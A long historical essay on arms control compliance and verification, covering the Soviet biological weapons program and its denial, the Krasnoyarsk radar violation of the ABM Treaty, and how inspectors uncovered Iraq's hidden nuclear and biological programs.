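Washington had made the two accusations together. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, published on the website of the former American arms control official Christopher Ford, quotes a 1984 US government report that accused Moscow in a single sentence of maintaining an offensive biological program and of "production, transfer and use of toxins". The first charge was correct, but anyone who had followed the yellow rain dispute had reason to doubt it, because the same officials backed both charges and much of the supporting intelligence was secret. Meselson, the best-known critic of the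 yellow rain charge, was also the scientist most involved in the Sverdlovsk question, and he could reasonably want independent evidence before accepting Washington's word again.

It is hard to say how much this delayed acceptance of the truth. Foreign governments had other reasons to discount such charges. As Leitenberg notes, Moscow had been falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, most famously during the Korean War.

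### Pasechnik's evidence and the quiet protest

Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, and British and American officials questioned him for several months. Satellite photographs could show a fermentation plant and the fences around it, but not what the plant was for. Pasechnik could explain that Biopreparat answered to the army and that his own institute in Leningrad worked on weapons, which outsiders had been unable to establish.

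Pasechnik was a single source, with direct knowledge mainly of his own institute. Defectors also depend on their hosts and may tell them what they want to hear, as the false finding on Iraq in 2003 showed. But later defectors supported his account, and Soviet leadership papers that emerged years afterward confirmed its main point, that an illegal program existed and the leaders knew about it.

The American and British governments protested in May 1990 but asked to settle the matter without public discussion. Mikhail Gorbachev was accepting German reunification and deep cuts in Soviet forces, and neither government wanted to weaken him. But keeping the pressure private also let Soviet leaders continue denying the program with little political damage.

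Gorbachev first told Western leaders that he didn't know but would find out. Later he said that the Soviet Union had no such weapons, but that he had heard the Americans did. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program while he was denying it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. He also gives reasons why Gorbachev may have been unable to stop it. Military officials habitually lied to the Politburo, food was running short in the cities, several republics were demanding independence, and by then Gorbachev was leaning on the hard-liners who controlled the army and the KGB.

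The pressure won one concession, a visit by a joint British and American team to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. These included the bacterial center at Obolensk, the virus center at Koltsovo and Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. At Obolensk the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories, claiming that quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo a member of the technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials denied it. In Leningrad the staff said that suspicious test equipment was for agricultural use.

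The inspectors found no weapons, but they knew from Pasechnik's descriptions which rooms mattered and could recognize false explanations. Without those descriptions, they might have left with only a bad impression. Even after the visits, the Soviet government continued to deny that it had an offensive program.

Moscow had insisted on visits in return. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Alibekov toured former weapons sites and laboratories in the United States. According to his memoir, he had expected to find the secret program that his superiors described, but saw no sign of it. He resigned soon after returning home and left for the United States in the fall of 1992, after Russia had admitted that the Soviet program existed. He could describe the whole organization, of which Pasechnik had run only one part, although not all of his claims have held up.

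### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral agreement

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the epidemic. By January 1992 he was president of an independent Russia that needed Western help, and Leitenberg writes that the United States forced him to admit the program publicly. He also told the American and British governments in private that Soviet leaders had lied to them. On 11 April he decreed an end to the program. The next month a Moscow newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk epidemic.

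This settled whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention, but not whether the violation had ended. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the program, but he kept them, including men who had advised him in January to continue it. He chose General Anatoly Kuntsevich to oversee disarmament, and Kuntsevich soon said in public that he doubted the epidemic had begun at the military site.

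After further defections, including that of another scientist from Pasechnik's institute, Britain and the United States concluded that the work was still going on. In September 1992 they pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Russia agreed to let the other two governments into the Defense Ministry's biological facilities, which the convention did not require.

The arrangement was reciprocal, and Russian negotiators used that to their advantage. British and American teams first visited Russian sites outside the Defense Ministry, while Russian teams visited drug company plants in the West. What the British and American teams saw up to 1994 strengthened their suspicions. Russia then refused visits to its military institutes until the three governments agreed on definitions and detailed rules, arguing that the lack of rules had led to false accusations. It also asked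 to see American military medical laboratories overseas. When Russian diplomats made concessions, defense officials reversed them. The talks stopped in 1996, after repeated appeals from President Clinton failed to interest Yeltsin.

Neither Washington nor London would press the point hard enough to endanger a president they wanted to keep in office. The Russian military had little to gain from opening the institutes and could delay indefinitely without formally refusing.

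Funding achieved more at the civilian sites, where American and European programs paid to convert facilities that had belonged to Biopreparat and the Agriculture Ministry. This gave Western governments regular access. Leitenberg considers it established that these facilities went on to do legitimate research and business. But the Defense Ministry's three main institutes, including the one at Sverdlovsk, stayed closed to outsiders.

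### The dispute over Russia today

The State Department most recently found, in its *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025), that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" in violation of the convention. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and that it can now produce and use biological weapons. American officials did not discuss the matter with their Russian counterparts in 2024, but the United States imposed new sanctions that year on Russian agencies and companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

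The published evidence does not fully support the conclusion. It includes costly renovation at the military virus institute in Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, where the Soviet army once made weapons from viruses. The department also notes that Russia has never listed its Defense Ministry sites in its annual reports to other members of the convention, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. This is good evidence that Russia is hiding its past and keeping inspectors out, but it does not show that anyone is making weapons in the renovated buildings. Any intelligence that does is still classified. President Putin gave some further cause for concern in 2012, when he called for weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones. According to Leitenberg, he had neither withdrawn nor explained the remark by 2014.

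Russia denies the charge. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reported that in 2021 the foreign ministry said an earlier edition of the American findings lacked conclusive evidence and amounted to "information noise".

Moscow also accuses the United States of violating the convention in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Russian general Alexei Rtishchev said newly declassified American documents supported the accusation. He cited a map of American-funded laboratories that had studied the causes of plague, anthrax and other diseases. Public health laboratories also study these diseases, so the map is not evidence of weapons. RT's *МИД* (2026) reported that a Russian diplomat told a committee of the UN General Assembly in October that Moscow was still waiting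 for answers from Washington.

The same month, an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts of the death, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Knox (2026) reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* that the State Department had formally asked Moscow for more information. Foreign governments again had to begin by asking Moscow what had happened, though the death does not prove that a weapons program exists.

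The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors who could examine either side's claims. Its members spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use the convention's procedure for complaints to the Security Council, which it asked to investigate the laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation.

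## The Krasnoyarsk radar, a violation too large to hide

The Soviet biological program worked in buildings that could pass for vaccine or pesticide plants. As that program grew, the Soviet government also broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar with a receiving antenna 80 meters high. The radar was too large to hide from the satellites that the treaty relied on for verification, so Soviet officials lied about its purpose.

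An ordinary radar dish has to turn to look in a new direction. A phased-array radar has a flat, fixed face covered with small antennas, and a computer steers the beam by adjusting the timing of each antenna's signal. The beam can move in milliseconds, so one radar can follow many objects at once. An early-warning radar spots missiles coming over the horizon and shows the size of an attack. A battle-management radar tracks individual warheads precisely enough to guide interceptors to them.

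The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, facing outward. A radar there detects missiles as early as possible but can't follow them once they have passed overhead toward targets inland. Nitze and Timbie, two advisers to Secretary of State George Shultz, wrote in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* that the negotiators had limited radars because they take longer to build than any other part of a missile defense.

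The Soviet radar stood at Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 740 kilometers to the south, and the antenna faced northeast across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory.

### Why the army built it inland

The Soviet early-warning network had a gap to the northeast, through which American submarines in the Pacific could have fired missiles. In September 1979, the Soviet government approved a plan to build a series of new stations, including a radar near Krasnoyarsk to close this gap (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*).

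A lawful station would have had to go somewhere like Norilsk, in the Arctic, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet arms control experts, wrote in a 1995 book quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the inland site after much internal debate, mainly because it was cheaper. According to Savel'yev and Detinov, nobody imagined how much political trouble it would cause.

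American intelligence agreed with the insiders, who had an interest in making the violation look like thrift. An internal CIA report from June 1986 explained that the radar was there to close the gap, and that the Soviets had put it near existing transport to save money. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) notes that the report stayed secret until 2000. A lawful solution might also have required two radars instead of one.

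The planners knew that the site conflicted with the treaty. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union hoped to get around this by classifying the station as a space-tracking radar, which the treaty allowed anywhere. Like the cover stories at the biological institutes, this description was partly true. A radar that can detect warheads in space can also detect satellites, and the military would certainly have used it for both. But the station was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala.

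Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, called the radar a violation in a speech in November 1986. Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee staff member whose papers also document the biological program, checked the claim for his superiors. In a note dated 24 December, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced the interior. He added that the Americans had heard the space-tracking explanation for some time and did not accept it. Soviet diplomats kept giving that explanation. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, who two years later signed the false reply about biological weapons, told reporters that the station was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

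Soviet leaders also discussed how to handle the charge in a memo of 21 November 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, published by the National Security Archive. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov, the head of the KGB and three other senior officials signed it. They did not write that the radar was illegal, but after discussing what to offer for it, they dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased and untrue, which comes close to admitting that this one was right.

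### Discovery and the failure of the cover story

An American satellite photographed the site in July 1983, when the radar was about half built. CIA analysts compared it with similar stations and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier, around the start of 1981. The first serious suspicion therefore came at most two and a half years after construction began, though nearly four years after the government's decision.

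The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* blamed the delay on cloud and the long Arctic night. Cloud is plausible, but the site is no farther north than Stockholm, where the sun rises every day of the year. Analysts may not have been looking there, since they had reason to expect new warning radars near the borders. *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attributed the discovery to a "routine sweep" of the eastern Soviet Union. In its first year or so, the site may also have looked like the foundations of any other large building.

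The Heritage paper came out on 5 August, so the secret lasted only a few weeks in Washington. That fall General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, asked the Soviet Union to stop building the radar until the two sides had settled the matter. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track manned spacecraft and help verify agreements on the use of space.

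Ellis replied that, from its position, the radar could not have watched Soviet spacecraft take off, enter orbit or land. Ellis added that it looked like stations the Soviet side had itself identified as early-warning radars, and that it filled the obvious gap in their coverage. The reply is in a secret American report that leaked to the Washington Times, where Gertz (1985) described it in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*.

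This was a much stronger case than yellow rain, because anyone with a map could see that Krasnoyarsk was not on the Soviet border. Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, and other prominent supporters of arms control publicly rejected the Soviet explanation. In 1987 the House of Representatives voted unanimously to call the radar a violation. By then people outside government could check for themselves, because Jane's Defence Weekly had published a photograph of the site from a Swedish commercial satellite service in April, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported.

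In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take three members of Congress to the Krasnoyarsk radar, along with their aides, an American scientist and some journalists. Hoffman writes that they took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and that nobody tried to stop them. The Central Committee had refused a similar visit that Velikhov proposed in February, to a laser test site that the Pentagon portrayed as a threat to satellites, partly because its staff feared that visitors would notice how old the equipment was.

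### A missile defense or a badly placed warning radar

Everyone in Washington agreed that the radar was illegal, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Some officials in the Reagan administration thought it could direct a missile defense over much of Soviet Asia. It stood fairly close to important Soviet missile fields, and a radar on the northeastern border would have given about six minutes' more warning of an attack. In a letter to Reagan, twenty senators argued that the Soviets would hardly have given up those minutes for a radar meant only for warning. They added that it would have about ten times the power of each radar in the missile defense the United States had planned in 1969. The letter appears with a July 1988 memo by Reagan's national security adviser, Powell, in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*.

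The design suggests that the radar was built for early warning rather than battle management. According to Podvig, radars of this type used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 meters, many times longer than those of the battle-management radar near Moscow. Long waves are good for spotting distant missiles, but they give less precise tracks, and nuclear explosions can easily blind the radars that use them. The visitors in 1987 found ordinary windows, an outside power supply and no protection against a nuclear blast. Anthony Battista, a technical expert in the group, thought it was an early-warning radar, and not a very good one.

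CIA analysts disagreed among themselves. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Gates had told Congress in writing that the radar was potentially quite vulnerable and had questioned the value of a defense that depended on a few exposed sites. Another CIA official, Lawrence Gershwin, pointed out that the radar could still pass its tracking data to other radars, which would then guide the interceptors. He cautioned that this capability did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide defense.

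Later evidence from Moscow supports the view that the radar was built for early warning. Soviet planners seem to have given up six minutes of warning to save on building costs, though the senators had assumed they would do so only for a missile defense. Podvig doubts that the gap in radar coverage was a serious danger, because the American missiles that could have come through it were not accurate enough for a disarming first strike.

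The treaty limited large radars so that each side would have years of notice before the other could deploy a defense. Shultz argued that even an unfinished radar in the interior shortened that notice, whatever the Soviets intended.

### The countercharge over Thule and Fylingdales

In 1972 the United States had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, none of them phased arrays. It later decided to replace them with phased arrays. The new radar at Thule was working by mid-1987, and construction at Fylingdales began in 1989. Soviet diplomats first complained about the two sites in 1983, soon after the Americans raised Krasnoyarsk. They argued that these were new early-warning radars and that neither was on the edge of American territory.

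Shultz and Shevardnadze argued about this in September 1988, in a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Shultz said the treaty had "grandfathered" the old sites, letting the United States keep and modernize them. When Shevardnadze asked whether the Greenland radar was a phased array, Shultz said he couldn't describe it, and Powell called the question irrelevant. Karpov said the Americans could legally have built such radars in Connecticut but not in Greenland. Shevardnadze offered to drop the complaint if a Soviet visit to Thule found no violation. Shultz replied that "what you see is not as important as what we say."

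He meant that the dispute was about law, since nobody denied that the radar existed. But the legal case was weaker than he suggested. In April 1980 the US Air Force had told Congress that it would not put phased arrays at the two sites, partly because they might conflict with the treaty. Asked in 1987 to rate the radars on a scale where 100 was the clearest possible violation, John Rhinelander, the legal adviser to the American negotiators, gave Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70. Sidney Graybeal, another member of the negotiating team, defended both.

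Still, the cases were not equivalent, because the United States had not disguised the purpose of its radars, and they were too far from American territory to help much in defending it. The Soviet leaders also valued the complaint as a bargaining tool. In their November 1987 memo, Shevardnadze and his colleagues noted that Moscow had repeatedly offered to mothball its radar if the Americans did the same with theirs.

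### Why correction took six years

| Date | What the Soviet Union offered | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | To stop construction | An end to the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales |
| October 1987 | A one-year halt to construction | Nothing |
| July 1988 | To remove the equipment but keep the buildings | American adherence to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty |
| September 1988 | To turn the station into an international space research center | Nothing, but much of the station would remain |
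| May 1989 | Complete dismantling, according to press reports | American adherence to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty |
| September 1989 | Complete dismantling | Nothing |

The "traditional reading" mattered to Moscow because of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a nationwide missile defense. In 1985 his administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed it to test new kinds of defenses in space, a view that nearly all the treaty's American negotiators rejected. Soviet leaders wanted to preserve the treaty, and dismantling the illegal radar was one of the few things they could offer in exchange.

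The Americans would not offer anything in return for correcting a violation, but they had trouble finding a penalty. In his 1988 memo, Powell told Reagan that his advisers were split over whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty. No agency had proposed suspending any of it. Some advisers warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

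Washington could, however, withhold a new agreement on strategic weapons, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted. At the end of the treaty's five-year review in Geneva in August 1988, *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) ruled out any such agreement while the radar existed. The American delegation had again refused to link dismantling the radar to any Soviet demand.

The two governments also disagreed about what it would take to remove the violation. Shevardnadze told Shultz it would be a pity to waste a big building full of costly equipment that scientists could use. Shultz feared that the Soviets could turn a research center back into a radar. Nitze and Timbie wanted both antennas and their buildings destroyed, so that starting again would take as long as it would have in 1972. The delegation's instructions for Geneva, published in the State Department's *Foreign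 Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, even called for blowing up the foundations.

In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming with Shultz's successor, James Baker, Shevardnadze finally admitted that the station was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had put it there for convenience and to save money. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the station, which was the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation" of the treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Hoffman calls the claim that the leaders were slow to learn the truth "dubious", because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed the memo about trading the radar.

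Shevardnadze presented the admission as proof that the Soviet Union now acknowledged and corrected its foreign policy mistakes. Vladimir Pasechnik defected the same month, and Soviet leaders continued to deny the biological program. The radar was easier to give up because the Americans already had photographs of it and it had never worked.

Dismantling had not begun by February 1990, though a large crane had reportedly arrived. Workers later tore the station down, and the gap in radar coverage to the northeast remained. *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik News, reported that a new early-warning radar in the same region was being tested and would enter service by the end of that year. The ABM Treaty no longer barred such a radar, because the United States had withdrawn from it in 2002.

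## Iraq's hidden nuclear program before 1991

Iraq did much of its secret nuclear work at a site that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year, whereas foreign visitors first reached the Krasnoyarsk radar four years after a satellite had found it.

Tuwaitha, a research center south of Baghdad, had hundreds of buildings. Iraq's safeguards agreement let inspectors into four places there: two research reactors, a fuel store and a small laboratory that made fuel. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), a former inspector's account, these took up little more than a quarter of the site.

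IAEA inspectors found Iraq's declared nuclear material where it should have been. The most sensitive item was reactor fuel made of highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for a power station and much more for a bomb. When the inspectors returned after the 1991 Gulf War, all of the fuel was still there.

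But inspectors couldn't normally enter even the building next door. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) notes that the agency needed firm grounds for suspecting a specific place before it could carry out a special inspection. Inspectors who saw only four places were unlikely to find such grounds. The timing of their visits also helped Iraq. Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's work in Iraq, said in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the American government laboratory PNNL, that inspectors came in April and November. Between visits, Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else.

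Safeguards were based on the assumption that states joining the NPT meant to keep their promise, and that national intelligence agencies would catch any that didn't. In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Dillon and Baute concede that safeguards failed but blame the design of the system rather than the inspectors. Both had led the IAEA's Iraq team, one after the other, so they had reason to defend their colleagues. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for the US Congress, likewise found that before 1991 the IAEA had neither the political backing nor the money to look for secret plants.

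### The turn to secrecy after Osirak

In 1976 Iraq bought a large research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israel believed that it would produce plutonium for weapons and bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Iraq responded by building an earth bank at least 30 meters high around the whole Tuwaitha site, with anti-aircraft guns on top. The bank looked like a reasonable precaution after an air raid, but it also kept inspectors, who moved around under heavy escort, from seeing what Iraq was building behind it.

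Scholars still dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or set off the effort to build one. *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 study based on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist" but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder route. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the program, told inspectors that enrichment could not have gone ahead without the attack.

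Jaffar had an obvious interest in blaming Israel. Albright (1997) points out in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraqi scientists were studying enrichment before Israel's raid on Osirak. In 1979 they had also estimated how much plutonium the reactor could make, though Iraq denied planning to make it outside safeguards. The scientists were probably already interested, and the raid probably got them political approval and money. The raid certainly made the program harder to monitor. A replacement reactor bought abroad would have come with inspectors, but Iraq found that it couldn't buy one and decided to do any work outside safeguards in the utmost secrecy.

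Later in 1981 an Iraqi review of enrichment methods recommended electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used it during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped it for a more efficient process and published much of the technology. Export controls did not cover the main equipment, and Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves, so foreign suppliers had little chance to notice the program. The method used enormous amounts of electricity and labor. Western experts thought it obsolete, and even in 1991 some were slow to believe that anyone would use it.

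Iraq was much less discreet about centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. A separate group began working on them in 1987 and shopped widely abroad, with help from German businessmen and engineers. Dillon and Baute think press reports from the late 1980s should have aroused suspicion. But the purchases pointed to centrifuges, while Iraq's most advanced enrichment work was electromagnetic.

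Iraq later said that it formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons and wanted the first by the summer of 1991. The program, code-named Petrochemical-3, cost more than $3 billion. Iraq presented its main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, as a factory for electrical transformers. It was also building a second plant of the same design farther north and a center for developing the weapon at Al Atheer.

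### How the program came out

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991. The coalition's first target list included two nuclear sites, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors eventually found more than twenty. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reported that the Pentagon said it had never bombed Furat, a site for making centrifuges, because it thought Furat was a general industrial plant. During the bombing, the Iraqis moved used reactor fuel from Tuwaitha to a farm, and American overhead surveillance missed it.

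Resolution 687 allowed inspectors to go anywhere in Iraq. In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons, although the IAEA had been measuring such material at Tuwaitha for years. Its second declaration, nine days later, listed mostly what the agency already knew about.

The first team arrived in mid-May and accounted for the fuel. But the Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha, wrecked some of them further after the bombing, and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the evidence. At Tarmiya, the inspectors saw a power supply far too large for a transformer factory and took photographs.

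In one of the PNNL interviews, Demetrius Perricos, the team's leader, said that a veteran of the wartime American program sorted the pictures into two piles in Vienna, one of large halls for the first stage of enrichment and one of smaller halls for the second. The veteran said this was the typical layout of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where he had worked.

Around the same time, Thorne writes, information "surfaced" about an electromagnetic program. That June, press reports credited an Iraqi defector with the information. Reconnaissance photographs also showed that, as soon as the first team left, Iraqis had dug up large discs buried outside Tuwaitha.

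A second team, under the American inspector David Kay, went to look for the discs. Guards at the Abu Ghraib barracks turned it away on 23 and 25 June, and by the time they let it in on the 26th, the equipment was gone. A few days later the team arrived unannounced at another military camp. While guards argued with the inspectors at the gate, two of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some with their loads only half covered. Iraqi soldiers fired at the inspectors, who still managed to photograph the convoy. One photograph showed a huge round magnet of the kind used for electromagnetic separation.

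Inspectors also wiped dust from surfaces and equipment, and analysts found traces of uranium in it that matched nothing Iraq had declared, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). Some traces contained so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could plausibly explain them. But dust sampling produced false positives, because one scientist unknowingly carried particles from their American laboratory to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors collected them.

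On 7 July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by several methods and to holding nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It still denied seeking a weapon and claimed it had always complied with the NPT.

In September 1991, acting on intelligence from member states, inspectors made surprise visits to two buildings in central Baghdad. In the first they found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the trunks by force and returned them early the next morning with some papers missing, but a few inspectors had hidden documents in their clothes. One of these was a progress report on the work at Al Atheer, which showed that Iraq was developing a bomb. At the second building, the Iraqis would not let the team leave with the documents it had collected. The inspectors stayed in the parking lot from 24 to 28 September, in front of television cameras, and kept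 them.

This proof came nearly ten years after Iraq had begun its secret enrichment program, and it was still incomplete. In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq hurried to disclose what it expected him to tell. It handed over more than half a million pages of hidden documents and revealed a plan to build a bomb quickly, which four years of the most intrusive inspections in IAEA history had missed. When inspectors later met Kamel, he added little about nuclear matters, according to Dillon and Baute.

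### How far Iraq was from a bomb

In August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and build one weapon within six months. A diversion that began just after an inspection in November might have gone unnoticed until April, nearly the full six months. The work was several months behind schedule when bombing stopped it.

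This plan explains much of the disagreement over how close Iraq came to a bomb. An American intelligence estimate quoted in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* was that Iraq could build one in six months to a year, but only if it already had highly enriched uranium. The Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002) put Iraq a year from a workable weapon before the war. Longer estimates assume that Iraq had to enrich the uranium itself, or count only a weapon that a missile could carry. Albright's figures, drawn partly from IAEA assessments, show how much the estimate depends on what is counted.

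| What Iraq would have had | Likely date without the war |
|---|---|
| One device made from reactor fuel | Mid to late 1991, if scientists solved the remaining technical problems |
| The first target quantity of weapons-grade uranium from Tarmiya | 1992 at the earliest with partly enriched uranium as feed, otherwise 1993 or later |
| A working centrifuge plant | A few years after 1991 |
| A warhead that would fit on a missile | Significantly later than the first device |

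The dates for Tarmiya depend on the plant working well, and its separators had problems that Albright thought might take many years to fix. Inspectors also never established how finished the bomb design was. Iraq insisted that it had made no engineering drawings or realistic model. Dillon and Baute found this hard to believe and assumed, as a precaution, that Iraq knew how to build a weapon. A single crude bomb by the end of 1991 was therefore possible but far from certain, and a usable arsenal was years away.

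### What the reforms would have changed

Iraq's near-success drove governments to strengthen nuclear verification considerably, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Each of the main reforms would have exposed a different part of the Iraqi program.

In 1996 the IAEA made swabbing surfaces for nuclear traces, known as environmental sampling, a regular measure. The IAEA says its instruments can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram. No plant can contain every particle, and people carry particles from room to room on their clothes and equipment. Swabbing the few places inspectors could enter in the 1980s might well have revealed that Iraq had run enrichment equipment at Tuwaitha.

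Sampling would have been much less useful for finding Tarmiya, because someone first had to send an inspector there. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that sampling the air across a whole country would be very expensive. It considered sampling rivers more practical, since a trace found in water can only have come from upstream.

Before the war, governments mostly withheld intelligence that could have shown inspectors where to look. Even in May 1991, Perricos had to negotiate for permission to show his team a single aerial photograph of Tuwaitha. Information from governments later led inspectors to both the magnets and the documents. If governments had shared such information in the 1980s, the IAEA might have been able to confront Iraq about its centrifuge purchases. Baute thinks this would have uncovered only part of the program, because almost nobody outside a core group of Iraqis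 knew about the electromagnetic work.

Intelligence can also mislead inspectors. Baute (2004) warns in *Timeline Iraq* that informants may embellish or invent stories that nobody can check, a danger that became clear before the 2003 war.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, supplements a state's safeguards agreement. It requires the state to declare more and gives inspectors access to more places, including other buildings at a nuclear site. Baute argues that under such powers Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, but Iraq could have moved the work elsewhere. It had already put its centrifuge group in a former water research center at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad. Inspectors with the full powers of Resolution 687 suspected the site but could not establish its role until Iraq confirmed it in 1995, and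 the protocol would have given them weaker powers.

In his PNNL interview, Baute called the powers under Resolution 687, which let inspectors go anywhere at any time and have access to any person or document, "dream conditions for verification". He doubted that a state would grant such powers unless forced to, and objected to newspapers describing the Additional Protocol as access "anytime, anywhere". The protocol is also voluntary, and a government that plans to cheat has the most reason to refuse it. In 2001 Dillon and Baute complained that governments were slow to adopt it and even slower to bring it into force.

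## Iraq's biological program and the false finding of 2003

While the IAEA was uncovering Iraq's nuclear program in 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was looking for a biological program that Iraq said did not exist. Iraq's first declarations, in April and May, listed no biological sites or materials. In August Iraq admitted to some germ warfare research at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, but claimed the work had never gone beyond the laboratory. Coalition bombing had already wrecked the buildings there.

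Iraq built its main weapons plant, Al Hakam, in 1988 to produce and store biological agents, but inspectors who went there in 1991 saw equipment being used to make, or try to make, yeast for animal feed. They noticed that the equipment was dual use but could not connect it to weapons. According to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), a review by the body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, Iraq had already stripped the plant of obvious signs of its earlier work. Al Hakam then ran as a civilian plant for four years and expanded.

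### The missing growth medium

Inspectors could ask foreign companies what Iraq had bought, even though they couldn't tell from a clean fermenter what Iraq had grown in it. Iraq's purchases included growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. In the autumn of 1994, according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM tried to draw up a "material balance", comparing what Iraq had acquired with what it could account for.

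In 1988 alone, an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections, and UNSCOM (1995) calculated from Iraq's declarations that the country's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

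Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake, made on behalf of the health ministry. But growth medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals buy it in packets of a kilogram or less, while this shipment had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had bought only a few types, which suited the production of known biological agents and did not include the ones hospitals use most. It had also bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, while the health ministry kept placing its usual small orders.

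Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals around the country, where rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, Iraq had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and had not resupplied the looted hospitals from its warehouses. Iraq first produced documents to support part of the story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

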